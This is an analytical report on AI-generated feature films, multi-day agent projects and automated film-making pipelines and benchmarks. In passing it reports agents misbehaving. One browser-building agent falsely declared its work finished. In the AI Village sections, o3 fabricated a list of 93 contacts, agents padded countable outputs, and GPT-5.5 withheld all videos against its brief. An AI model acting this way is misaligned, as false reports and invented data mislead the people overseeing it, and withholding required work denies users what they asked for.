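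Other verdicts on the film are less useful. Fortress of Solitude called it "cold, lifeless, boring, unoriginal, and cheap", apparently based only on the trailer, and Bleasdale's jokes about the script are also based on the trailer. TechNode reports that Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, felt real empathy for the characters after seeing an early cut, but Russell has announced two AI features of his own with Higgsfield.

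Semafor thought the writing was the strongest part of *The Cully Hill Boys* and credited the human screenwriter for it. The images sometimes looked unreal and over-polished, and one character reacted far too calmly to a violent beating.

*Odysseus: The Fall* fared worse. Critics found it hard to sit through, only partly because of its length, according to gen-ai.news, which draws on a review in The Verge.

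There is little evidence of how audiences received *Flames of Dachen* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Speakers at a Beijing seminar on *Flames of Dachen*, a Chinese film, praised it highly, and it had more than 1.45 million views in its first three days online, but neither fact is good evidence of whether ordinary viewers liked it. Camp (2026) reports in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* that *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had no critics' reviews by 6 December. The audience comments Camp quotes range from "deeply resonant" to "boring", and one commenter admired the pictures but thought the story was badly lacking. Camp adds that there is no way to know whether the commenters had seen the film.

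### Faults of the generator and faults of direction

Any remaining faults that come from the video generators will also appear in a film made by an agent using the same generators, however well it plans. A better director could avoid the faults that come from direction, and in principle that director could be an agent.

The acting problems seem to come at least partly from the generators. Barlow's complaint about human moments in *Hell Grind* resembles Semafor's about the beating in *The Cully Hill Boys*. Mendiboure found calm dialogue scenes much harder to make than fights. He is an experienced director and could spend hours on a few seconds of footage, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

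One of Mendiboure's difficulties was the 180-degree rule. When two people talk, the camera normally stays on one side of an imaginary line between them, so that one always faces left and the other right. If it crosses the line, they seem to have swapped places or turned away from each other. He says the generators often broke this rule when he asked for a reverse angle. The mistake appears only when two clips play in sequence, even if each looks perfect alone, so he edited the film as he generated it, often during the eight to eighteen minutes that Seedance could take to generate a clip.

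Semafor attributes the flat reaction in *The Cully Hill Boys* to "prompt fatigue" and compares poor prompting to bad acting, which would make the flatness a fault of direction. But viewers can't tell from the final film whether the crew forgot to prompt for pain or prompted for it repeatedly without getting it.

The people in charge are mostly responsible for dialogue and story. Someone presumably wrote "Cool!" for the dying man. Even if Seedance added the line without being prompted to, someone watched the clip and left it in. People also chose the length of *Odysseus: The Fall*. Higgsfield's two films also suggest that the writing depends on the people in charge, since it went from a weakness to a strength within three months. The comparison is imperfect because the films had different reviewers and the second had four times the budget.

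Crews can also work around a weak generator. London's team used recorded human voices, so the delivery of lines didn't depend on the generator. Mendiboure updated his reference pictures whenever a character was injured, which kept the wounds from vanishing in the next scene. When Seedance departed from his prompt and placed the camera high and close for a confession, he judged the result better than the profile shot he had planned and rewrote his shot list around it.

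A proper test would give several directors, some of them AI agents, the same script, generator and budget. None of these films comes close to that. *Hell Grind*, *Flames of Dachen* and *Catacombs* all used Seedance 2 but differ in almost everything else.

### The work left for an agent

*Hell Grind* is fairly strong evidence that by May 2026 video generators could produce the footage for a whole feature with recognisable characters, which Barlow confirmed after watching it to the end. The inconsistent faces in Snider's film two months later were therefore avoidable with the technology of the time. He used older, cheaper generators, and Higgsfield's reported computing bill was about 40 times what his entire production would have cost at list prices.

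But a generator that can produce the right shot in 64 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise that shot. If the rest of *Hell Grind* took as many attempts as the first 25 minutes, the crew generated about 61,000 clips of 15 seconds each, or more than 250 hours of video. Fifteen people could divide the footage and watch it all in two weeks, at a little over an hour a day each. An agent that looked at just one frame per second would have to examine more than 900,000 images.

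As far as their makers' accounts show, nobody in these productions handed that choice to an agent. But agents may have done more of the surrounding work than they are credited with, especially if language models wrote the long prompts. In *Artificial Imagination*, Hooroo Jackson published his complete conversations with GPT and Claude from the six months he spent making an earlier animated feature, *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, by himself, so readers can see what he asked for and what he got back. A similar record from Higgsfield would show whether its 15 people directed every shot of *Hell Grind* or mostly approved what a language model had proposed.

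## Multi-day agent runs in novels, games and software

Snider's film could have failed because agents lose their way over several days, or because they can't judge pictures and sound. Novels and software help separate these explanations, because a language model can read a novel directly and ordinary programs can test software. If agents also fail at novels, poor judgment of pictures and sound can't be the only problem. Losing their way can't be the only problem either if they can keep a software project going for weeks.

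Four projects from 2026 have unusually full accounts by the people who ran them. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how agents wrote a web browser at Cursor, which makes software for programmers. The charity AI Digest runs the AI Village, a standing group of agents that pursue goals in public. Its *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) records how they made a role-playing game. Pham, Chang and Iyyer had agents write whole novels for the University of Maryland's *Autofiction*.

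| | Compiler | Browser | Game | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly GPT-5.2 | Several, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Time | Two weeks | One week | Two goals in March, nine and five days long | Not published |
| Agents | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | At least nine | About 200 separate jobs per book |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not published | Part of a budget of about $10,000 a month | $120 to $250 per book at list prices |
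| Memory between sessions | Shared code, progress notes | Shared code, handover reports, summaries | Shared code, each agent's own notes | Outline, style guide, continuity sheet |
| Checks | Test suites, an existing compiler | Rust compiler, web standards, screenshots | Automated tests, play by agents, then by people | Reviews by other agents |
| Human input after the start | New tests and new ways of testing | None during the week, new instructions between runs | Occasional messages, then players' comments | Debugging, restarts, a few rescues |
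| Result | Works, but produces slow code | Shows real pages, with faults | Playable, but a tester found it no fun | Complete, but often incoherent |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the same projects might turn out better today.

### Two weeks on a compiler

The two weeks of work on the compiler were split into nearly 2,000 Claude sessions, so no single agent worked for the whole period. Carlini's scaffold, a short script, started Claude, waited for it to finish a task and started it again with the same instructions. If all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted under three hours.

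Each session began in a fresh working environment, with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent copied the shared code, read the notes from earlier sessions and chose a task. It claimed the task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would take it. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of the fixes that had failed, so the next agent wouldn't have to try them again.

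The script also kept agents from deciding when to stop, which they do badly. Snider's models stopped once the largest problems were gone, whereas Carlini's loop was set to start new sessions indefinitely. Claude once ended the loop by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it. With such a loop, a person has to decide when the work is finished.

A loop like this is useful only if the agents can tell whether they are making progress, and Carlini put most of his effort into making that possible. He collected existing compiler test suites and designed new tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

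The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Unlike a test suite, which contains hundreds of separate problems, the kernel was one large problem, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then look for a different bug.

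Carlini's new tests were interventions by the definition used here, because he wrote them in response to the agents' mistakes and they determined what the agents did next. He nevertheless describes the agents as working "without active human intervention". The tests served the same purpose as Snider's notes, but a program could rerun them after every change. Films have no equivalent of GCC, because nobody can replace half the scenes with scenes known to be right and check whether the story then works.

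The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99% of most test suites and can build Linux for three families of processor. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. It still calls GCC for the code that runs at one early stage of starting an ordinary PC, because its own version of that code came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs frequently broke what already worked. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and judged it a competent textbook implementation, of the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce.

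### A week on a browser

Lin first asked a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, to plan a browser and kept telling it to "keep going". It lost track of what it was doing and often declared success when it was far from finished. Snider had much the same complaint about his 400 lines of notes, so this failure probably has little to do with film.

Adding agents didn't solve the problem by itself. At first Lin gave them equal roles and a shared file for claiming tasks. They failed to release the file, and 20 agents did about as much work as one to three would have. They also avoided hard tasks, since no agent was responsible for the whole project. A later version put one agent in charge of nearly everything, including planning, reviewing and merging. It would stop working at random, do the workers' jobs itself and again announce too early that it had finished.

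In the design that worked, planning agents write no code. They divide the project into parts, pass large parts to other planners and give small tasks to workers. Each worker has information only about its own task. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report on what it did, possible problems and any departures from the instructions. The planner uses the report to decide on the next tasks. Long-running agents summarise their context when it fills up, and they must rewrite their working notes often instead of adding to the end.

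This system ran for a week and made ten million tool calls, roughly 2,500 times the number estimated earlier for a 100-minute film. Nobody intervened during the run, and Lin said the only thing a person could have done was stop it (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes another, longer Cursor project, in which agents spent over three weeks converting the company's own code. The result passed the automated checks but still needed careful review.

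People changed the instructions between runs of the browser project. The first version's design couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on his own specification. When he told the agents to implement web standards, they spent their time on features that few sites use. He also found that "generate many tasks" produced only a handful, while a request for 20 to 100 tasks produced far more ambitious plans. Snider's request for a "feature-length" film, which led to a 49-minute storyboard, may have gone wrong in the same way.

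The agents had several ways to check their work. They had copies of the official web standards, and they wrote in Rust, a programming language that rejects many kinds of faulty code before it runs. They also took screenshots of their pages and compared them with a correct image. So a model can make good use of pictures when it has a correct one to compare them with, but an agent directing an original film would not have one.

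Willison saw the browser load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly but usably. One agent had turned off JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because other agents were still building support for it. According to his notes, reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Google's homepage looked mostly right when he tried the browser himself, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Fortune (2026) called the project buggy and incomplete, and warned that running swarms of agents for days or weeks is expensive.

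*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who directed a single agent for three days and produced a working browser of 20,000 lines. The browser from Cursor's swarm had about 1.6 million. The two may differ a lot in what they can do, so the comparison is rough, but one person's direction seems to have replaced a great deal of computing.

Steering can also consist of many small acts. During a software build described on Mika's tech blog, the operator wrote none of the platform's code but stepped in about 55 times in two and a half days, or nearly once an hour. Some of these interventions only granted permission or repaired infrastructure. Others corrected the coordinating agent, and the count doesn't measure how much the build depended on those corrections.

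### Restarting when the context fills

Carlini's agents started afresh after every task. In the AI Village, sessions end because the context window has limited room. The Village runs for four hours every weekday, and AI Digest usually sets a new goal each week. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains how an agent gets from one session to the next:

1. The scaffold gives the agent its instructions, its memory (a text that it wrote itself), the latest group messages and its own recent actions.
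2. Every click, command and message adds to this material. After 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to use a tool called "consolidate".
3. The tool asks the agent to write down everything it wants to remember from the current session.
4. The scaffold adds this note to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the updated memory but not the old actions.
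5. When the memory itself grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form.

Agents have worked this way for months. The weakness of the method is that an agent loses track of anything it leaves out of its notes. A search tool can answer questions about earlier days, but the agent will only use it if it suspects it has forgotten something. Binksmith says an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. Similarly, an agent that left a character's scar out of its notes would have no reason to search for it.

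The notes also have to be short. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that in a one-day exercise in May 2026, the agents found that they had a limit of 7,500 characters, or about 1,250 words, when they had to shorten their memories. That would leave fewer than two words for each clip in a feature. A film-making agent would have to keep most of what it needs to remember in other files, as in Carlini's project, and its notes would need instructions for when to open them.

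Memory can preserve mistakes as well as facts. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event the agents were organising. The other agents believed it, and they wasted more than eight hours as a result, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

### A game that passed its tests

The Village agents began their role-playing game on 5 March 2026 and had nine days, weekend included. They produced about 63,000 lines of code, another 57,000 lines of tests, and more than 30 game systems, such as combat, crafting and quests. They managed this despite an unusual handicap. Each morning every agent rolled a die, and any that rolled a one had to spend the day secretly hiding references to eggs in the game. (AI Digest has Claude models write its summaries of these projects, and it warns that they may contain errors.)

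The following week's goal was to make the game fun. *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026) describes how AI Digest split the agents into two teams with separate copies of the game and gave each team a different lead designer on each of the first three days. The designers were to play the game as a demanding human fan of the genre would. They soon found that the quest system didn't work at all and that the victory screen showed the player's health as zero out of zero. The first week's tests had evidently missed these faults, which a player would notice within minutes.

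The agents made repairs, and by the second day more than 3,950 tests passed. On the fourth day, people played the game. One gave 37 comments, including "overall I don't find the game fun tbh". Combat was dull because players could keep pressing attack until the enemies died. The agents sorted the comments by urgency and worked through many of them. To make the game more fun, one team renamed it *Chronicles of Aethermere* and gave it a fantasy setting. These changes didn't improve the combat, but the team also gave players choices to make when they gained a level.

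In Claude Sonnet 4.6's assessment, the agents were "better at catching what was broken than why it felt unsatisfying". The combat was dull because of its rules, which the agents had written themselves and could read at any time, so weak vision can't explain this weakness.

When nothing measured quality, the agents tended to increase whatever they could count. In April, AI Digest asked them to build interactive worlds. *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) reports that some results were impressive, but many agents raced to expand, with six-figure numbers of "secrets" and thousands of generated pages, far more than any visitor could explore.

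### Novels written by agents

A novel is much easier to keep track of than a film. An 81,000-word novel takes up a little over 100,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token context window can reread the whole book before it changes a sentence.

In some pipelines, there is still no agent that ever holds the full manuscript. magech (2026) describes one in which seven agents each handle a different stage. The writing agent drafts three to five chapters, clears its context, reads the outline from disk and carries on. The pipeline completed an 81,141-word romance called *Mountain Haven*, though the only account of how this worked comes from its maker.

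The Maryland project is better documented. A person writes the premise, and an agent turns it into an outline. Other agents draft the chapters in parallel, so the agent on chapter 12 presumably works from the plan for chapter 11, not its text. GPT-5.4 reviews the individual chapters. Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted them, then reviews the whole book for problems that run across chapters. It counts repeated phrases with an ordinary text search, which is more reliable than its own impression. Agents then revise the text based on the findings, and the cycle can repeat.

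Autofiction's *Artifacts*, the archive of the finished books, contains the files that pass from one job to the next, including chapter plans, a style guide and a continuity sheet. Nobody edited the novels' text by hand, but the researchers adjusted prompts, fixed pipeline failures and restarted some runs, and a small number of books needed a manual rescue. The researchers say only that a run takes substantial time, so the novels show that agents can complete a long work but provide little evidence of how many days they can keep working.

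*AutoFiction* (2026), the project's conference paper, reports mixed first comments from readers of the 41 published books. Readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but the novels often lacked coherence over long stretches, repeated concepts, wandered into distracting details and had weak dialogue. The pipeline checks for continuity errors, repetition between chapters and flat dialogue, so either the reviewing agents missed many of these faults or the revising agents couldn't repair them. Many of the books came from earlier versions of the pipeline that lacked some of these checks, so the latest books may be better.

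Some of the trouble seems to come from length. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained specifically to write books from a plan. The model learned to make the plans, but it followed both the plan and the original request less closely as a book went on.

Other faults appear in short stories too. *StoryScope* (2026), a study by the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, examined more than 50,000 AI-written stories. According to 404 Media, it found that AI stories over-explain their themes and prefer tidy, single-thread plots, while human authors make their characters' choices more morally ambiguous. Claude's stories were notably flat in how events escalated. An agent that kept perfect notes would still produce the same flat escalation in a novel or screenplay.

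### Videos made in the AI Village

The Village project closest to film began on 18 May 2026, when AI Digest asked each agent to run a YouTube channel for a week. It allowed one to ten videos per channel and asked for quality over quantity. Several agents published ten on the first day. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that a staff member told the agents that most of them had uploaded "a lot of low quality videos" and limited them to one a day. One agent later called its own ten "illustrated blog posts, not compelling videos".

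After the reprimand, the agents reviewed each other's work scene by scene and caught real faults, such as overlapping labels and dead air at the end. They could have done this on the first day, since the request for quality was in the original message. Their ability to see and hear can't have changed overnight, so they failed on the first day at least partly because they hadn't checked their work.

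GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because it couldn't finish checking the sound and wouldn't release videos it hadn't reviewed. The same caution would have helped the agents that delivered silent films in the tests by Xu and colleagues. But GPT-5.5's brief asked for at least one video, and an unattended film production that ended this way would not deliver a film.

Even finished work can fail to reach an audience. In the last days of 2025, Village agents made more than 52 exhibits for an online museum, but only six were visible on its public page, according to AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*.

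### Tests, training and taste

Agents can therefore work on software for a week or more if the scaffold divides the work into short jobs and they can use tests to find what is wrong. When only a reader or player can tell what is wrong, agents still produce complete works, but plots lose coherence, dialogue is flat, and games can be dull even when they pass every test. Snider's agents also had poor vision and hearing.

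Training may also explain part of the difference, because AI companies put more effort into making models good at programming than at fiction. The model in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* has only 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, yet it beat much larger general models in its makers' own evaluation of writing quality. Better training for fiction might improve novels a good deal even if nobody invents a test for them.

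Written criteria are a partial substitute for tests. Anthropic had one agent design web pages and another grade them. The grader judged how well a page followed stated principles, such as whether it felt like a coherent whole, rather than whether it was beautiful. The Maryland pipeline applies a similar idea to novels, using separate reviewers with lists of known faults, but its readers still complained of repetition and weak dialogue.

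## Film-making systems with a fixed workflow

The agents that wrote the Maryland novels followed an order set by researchers, with the outline first, then the chapters, then the reviews. Several research groups have built film-making systems that work the same way. An ordinary program controls the order of the steps, and a language model generates the story. The program calls the model for each step, passes the output to the next step and ends after the last one.

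The models can't stop too early, as Snider's agents did, because the program controls when the work ends. But a fixed workflow doesn't guarantee a coherent film, and it makes it harder to tell how much the models did by themselves.

### Language models as a film crew

The design dates from early 2025, when *FILMAGENT* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had the language model GPT-4o play a director, a screenwriter, actors and cinematographers who criticised each other's drafts. The system then staged the script in 15 virtual locations with 272 preset camera shots. People rated the films made from 15 story ideas an average of 3.98 out of 5. The group of GPT-4o agents also did better than a single copy of OpenAI's o1, a more advanced model.

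Two months later, *Automated Movie Generation via Multi-Agent CoT Planning* (Wu, Zhu and Shou, 2025) introduced MovieAgent, which uses image and video generators instead of virtual sets. MovieAgent divides a synopsis into sections, the sections into scenes and the scenes into shots, and a different agent role handles each division. A person supplies the synopsis and a portrait and voice sample for each character.

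Both papers call the roles agents, although many of them only answer a request and pass the answer on. Later systems kept the division of labour but used video generators instead of 3D sets. A generator has to draw a kitchen again for every shot, so the kitchen may look different from one shot to the next, which doesn't happen with a 3D set.

### A record of the story's state

FilmWorld, a system from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, deals with this problem by keeping an explicit record of everything that can change. Zuo, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FilmWorld*, describe a film as a world of characters, places and props. Each has a state at every shot, such as a character's age and clothes or the weather in a street. Wₜ stands for all these states together at shot t, and two formulas govern how the film proceeds:

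- vₜ = R(Wₜ, dₜ). The system renders shot t from the current state and a shot directive dₜ, which gives the framing, the action and who is present.
- Wₜ₊₁ = T(Wₜ, pₜ). A plot event pₜ then updates the state for the next shot.

Suppose a rope snaps and cuts a sailor's right cheek. His part of the record could run as follows:

| Shot | State before the shot (Wₜ) | Shot directive (dₜ) | Plot event (pₜ) |
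|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unhurt | Wide shot, he hauls on a rope | None |
| 2 | Unhurt | Close-up, the rope snaps and hits his face | Cut on right cheek |
| 3 | Cut on right cheek | Medium shot, he ties down the sail | None |
| 4 | Cut on right cheek | Close-up, the cook dresses the wound | Bandage on right cheek |
| 5 | Bandage on right cheek | Wide shot, he argues with the captain | Weeks pass, the wound heals |
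| 6 | Scar on right cheek | Medium shot, he enters a tavern | None |

Shot 2 starts from an unhurt face because the injury happens during the shot. The update then carries the cut into shot 3, whose directive doesn't mention it. Without this record, the system would have to keep the whole story in its context window or reread the text for every shot to work out whether the sailor is hurt.

Zuo and colleagues use an injured character to explain why a film needs this record, and their formal definition includes physical condition. But the system they built records only a character's identity, stage of life and costume. The written description of how each shot ends might carry the cut into the next shot, but the sailor would get a new reference picture only if the language model treated the bandage as part of his costume. Their main example of a character who changes is a revolutionary with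 five states, all of them costumes, from everyday clothes to what he wears at his execution. FilmWorld's results don't show that it can keep a wound consistent between shots, though adding a field for injuries doesn't sound hard.

### Why the states come before the pictures

FilmWorld works through a story in six steps:

1. A language model divides the text into scenes and works out which names refer to the same person, such as "the detective" and "Sherlock".
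2. It gives each character, place and prop a state. Every distinct combination, such as one person at one age in one costume, gets its own identifier.
3. An image generator makes one reference picture for each identifier. Every later shot with the same identifier uses the same picture.
4. The language model plans the shots and describes how each one ends, so that the next can start from there.
5. The generators turn the reference pictures into keyframes and the keyframes into clips.
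6. A model that can see checks every keyframe and clip against the plan and asks for up to three corrections. The system keeps the best version.

FilmWorld prevents drift from building up by settling all the states before it generates the first keyframe. If a system instead drew each shot from the last frame of the previous one, and each generation changed the sailor's face by a small random amount, the changes would accumulate, and after 100 shots the typical error would be about ten times as large as after one. FilmWorld draws his face in shot 100 from the same reference picture as in shot 1, so shot 100 contains only its own error. A bad clip can't spoil later ones, because the system never uses a finished clip to make another.

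It can also generate many shots at once. With six processes in parallel, keyframes took an average of 0.11 minutes per shot, compared with an estimated 0.61 minutes when generated one after another. At those rates, keyframes for 750 shots would take less than an hour and a half instead of over seven and a half hours, not including the time to generate video.

The method has two weaknesses. A mistake in a reference picture reaches every shot that uses it, as with the scar on the wrong cheek in the earlier example. The record also describes the plan rather than the footage. If the video generator shows a jug breaking and the story needs that jug later, the record still lists it as whole, and only the check in step 6 can catch the error.

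The checking model accepted 62.6% of clips on the first attempt for the easiest stories and 51.7% for the hardest. Each further round of corrections fixed only about half as many shots as the round before. Snider similarly found that a shot that failed once tended to fail again. The remaining faults included impossible anatomy, unnatural movement and objects that slid around a room. In the examples Zuo and colleagues published, the state and the directive were correct, and the generator introduced the faults. The checking model often missed such errors because they were small compared with the whole picture.

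### Fifteen short stories

Zuo and colleagues also built a test, FilmEval, with 15 source texts that they call novels, though most readers would call them short stories. The six English texts have between 1,015 and 2,733 words, and the nine Chinese texts have fewer than 5,000 characters each. The texts based on works by Chekhov, Maupassant and other authors were rewritten to fit the test's limits. From texts of this length, FilmWorld aims to make films of 5 to 30 minutes with 50 to 300 shots. The novel Snider adapted is almost 19 times as long as the longest English text.

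FilmEval has nine metrics in three groups:

- Cinematic presentation covers picture quality, storytelling and pacing, and sound.
- Film consistency covers whether characters, places and objects stay the same.
- Novel fidelity covers invented content, errors of logic, and how many of the story's details reach the screen.

FilmWorld was compared with five other systems. All six used the same language model, image generator and video generator, so the differences in results should come from the workflows. Six people also rated all 90 films.

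| System | Automated score out of 100 | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FilmWorld | 89.4 | 4.25 |
| VideoClaw | 84.2 | 3.33 |
| MovieAgent | 84.0 | 3.13 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 82.0 | 3.03 |
| ViMax | 81.1 | 2.87 |
| MM-StoryAgent | 80.5 | 2.42 |

The automated judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also planned the films. This could have biased its scores towards its own storytelling, but it planned the films for all six systems, and the human raters ranked the systems in the same order. Its scores for single films were much less reliable. Those for novel fidelity correlated fairly well with the human ratings (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those for cinematic presentation correlated only weakly (0.33). An automated judge of this kind can apparently check whether a film follows the novel's plot, but it is a poor guide to whether the film looks good.

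FilmWorld's largest lead was in fidelity to the story. On the hardest stories, it scored 86.2 for restoring the story's details, while MovieAgent scored 69.2. The automated judge rated FilmWorld only about one point above the next best system in cinematic presentation, though people saw a clearer difference.

Zuo and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and remade the films of three stories. The full system averaged 90.15 on these stories. Without the record of states, the average fell to 84.28, and the score for consistent characters dropped from 82.12 to 54.50. Removing the mechanism that carries movement and position from one shot to the next lowered the average by about two points, as did removing the checks. With only three stories, differences of two points are weak evidence, but a drop of almost 28 points in character consistency is hard to attribute to chance.

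The record mattered much less for the plot, where removing it lowered the score for story logic only from 99.67 to 96.67. This may be because a language model can easily keep track of a 2,000-word story without the record. A novel would be a proper test. FilmWorld scored as well on the hard stories as on the easy ones, but its hard stories have at most six main characters and five important places.

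### One plan, many short windows

*CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) also keeps a record of the story but makes the pictures differently. A language model writes one storyboard for the whole story. Even the newest video generators can't make a long film in one pass, so a second model renders the storyboard in story order, in short windows that can each contain several shots. Lu and colleagues limited the windows to eight seconds in training, because of their computing budget, and to seven in the tests.

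The storyboard lists every recurring character, object and place, and gives each shot's camera position, action and visible changes. Ordinary code carries clothing and held objects forward from shot to shot. If a woman puts on a red coat in shot 3, the code adds the coat to her description in every later shot until the storyboard records another change. The language model tracks posture and visible marks such as wounds, because code can't easily distinguish a lasting mark from a passing expression.

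Unlike FilmWorld, CaT-Movie uses its own earlier frames as references, which could let errors build up again. Its code therefore picks the clearest early view of each character since the last planned change in appearance, and keeps using it instead of switching to the latest frame. When Lu and colleagues made the system use recent shots instead, the share of character checks it passed fell from 58% to 49%. With a renderer trained without any earlier frames, the share fell to 29%.

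Some systems keep a face stable by repeating the previous camera angle, even when the storyboard specifies a new one. StoryMem, an earlier system that stores past frames, did this at 114 of 674 planned angle changes. In their test, Lu and colleagues therefore count a character as consistent across one of these changes only if the camera moves to a new position.

Under this rule, CaT-Movie made 97% of the planned changes and passed 65% of the checks on characters. It passed 79% of the checks on whether a change was still there when a character or object reappeared, but only 47% of those on whether the change appeared in the right shot. A sailor could therefore appear with a bandage that the audience never saw anyone put on. The two scores likely differ because the code repeats the outcome of a change in later prompts.

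Lu and colleagues compared code with a language model for describing characters' clothes in each shot. The two language models they tested as planners each recorded only about half of the outfit changes in the stories. When a change had been recorded, the code described the new clothes correctly 66% of the time. The weaker planner got only 35% of the recorded changes right when asked to restate everyone's clothes in every shot. This suggests that code can keep an agent from forgetting changes it has recorded, but can't supply the ones it missed.

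The 92 test stories last at most a minute each, while a 100-minute film would need more than 850 seven-second windows. CaT-Movie passed about as many character checks after long gaps as after short ones, which is encouraging, but even the long gaps in these stories are well under a minute.

### Faults between the shots

The makers of both systems tested them on their own benchmarks. In *DirectorBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four workflows built by other teams and by their own employer, ByteDance. They wrote 80 detailed video specifications and had a panel of automated judges check the results against up to 40 criteria, with scores from 0 to 1.

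The workflows did fairly well at including what the user asked for, averaging 0.71. Their three lowest scores were on measures that depend on how parts fit together: transitions between shots (an average of 0.256), coherence over time (0.405), and the match between picture and sound (0.416). Even the best workflow scored only 0.356 on transitions. Fourteen human raters reached the same broad conclusion.

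The two commercial workflows had opposite weaknesses. ByteDance's Dreamina turns each part of a request into a separate edit, so it followed instructions closely but scored only 0.22 for transitions. Kling's agent lays out the whole storyboard on a shared canvas before it generates anything. Its shots fitted together better, but it followed fewer of the detailed instructions.

MovieAgent scored just 0.08 on DirectorBench for keeping to the user's requirements, although it came second in fidelity on FilmEval. FilmEval measures whether the film preserves the story, while DirectorBench's prompts also specify camera movements, lighting and sound, so a workflow that retells a plot well may still miss most of what a director would ask for.

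### How defects pass down the chain

DirectorBench locates faults in finished videos but can't identify which stage caused them. For *DramaChain Bench*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their workflow to make 20 short dramas of three episodes each, and scored the output each stage passed to the next. People supplied the scripts. The workflow stopped at the assembled drama and didn't add separate music, sound design or colour grading.

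Three professional raters scored each item out of 5, where 3 separates usable work from work that needs to be redone. An automated judge also scored the items.

| Item | Human score | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Single keyframe | 3.21 | 3.62 |
| All keyframes of an episode | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Single clip | 3.44 | 3.09 |
| All clips of an episode | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Finished drama | 2.61 | 3.03 |

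The human scores fall when raters see the parts together. They don't fall steadily from stage to stage, since single clips scored higher than single keyframes. On average, the clips were usable but the complete dramas were not. In one episode, raters gave the individual clips between 3.23 and 4.00 but the whole sequence only 1.67, because characters, rooms and actions didn't match.

Shi and colleagues tested how much early defects affect later stages by replacing either the model that wrote the storyboard or the one that drew the keyframes with a weaker model. They kept the video generator the same. In automated scoring of four dramas, single clips lost 0.07 to 0.13 points, while the finished dramas lost 0.25 to 0.83.

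One storyboard, for example, put three speakers in a single shot without specifying who said which line. The video generator may then produce a good-looking clip with the wrong person talking. No later stage in this workflow can change the storyboard, so the error stays in the finished film. Checking clips individually would have missed most of the damage.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. People did not rate the dramas made with weaker models, and the automated judge scored the other finished dramas an average of 0.42 points higher than people did. It also barely agreed with them on how watchable individual dramas were. The criteria for clips also differ from those for dramas. If a storyboard leaves out an event, the drama loses points even though every clip is as good as before. Part of the larger loss may therefore come from the difference in criteria rather than from many small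 defects adding up.

Some defects would be cheap to catch early. The automated judge gave storyboards their lowest score, 2.74, for rhythm, which includes whether the actions fit the time available. People scored rhythm higher, at 3.47. Timing also troubled Snider, and Shi and colleagues point out that software can check it before anyone pays for an image.

Newer models are also improving the results. Seedance 2.5 raised the automated score for a finished drama to 3.70, from 3.30 with Seedance 2.0, but Seedance 2.5 made only some of the animated dramas and allowed longer clips. GPT-6 Astra wrote the highest-scoring storyboards. No human ratings support either result.

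### Who supplied the autonomy

All these systems turn a brief into a finished video without human intervention in the sense used here, because their designers did their work before the brief arrived. But the designers made many decisions that an independent agent would have to make itself.

| System | What people supplied | What language models decided |
|---|---|---|
| FilmAgent | Story idea, virtual sets, lists of positions, gestures and shots | Characters, plot, dialogue, choices from the lists |
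| MovieAgent | Synopsis, portraits, voice samples | Scenes, shots, details of camera and lighting |
| FilmWorld | Short story, kinds of state to track, rules for retries | States, shots, movement, which shots to redo |
| CaT-Movie | Request, code that carries clothes and objects forward | Storyboard, including when something changes |
| Workflow in DramaChain Bench | Complete script | Storyboard and descriptions of the shots |

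People also chose the order of the steps and the stopping point in each of these systems. A complete film from FilmWorld is therefore little evidence of whether its language model would have kept going on its own, because the program gave the model no option to stop.

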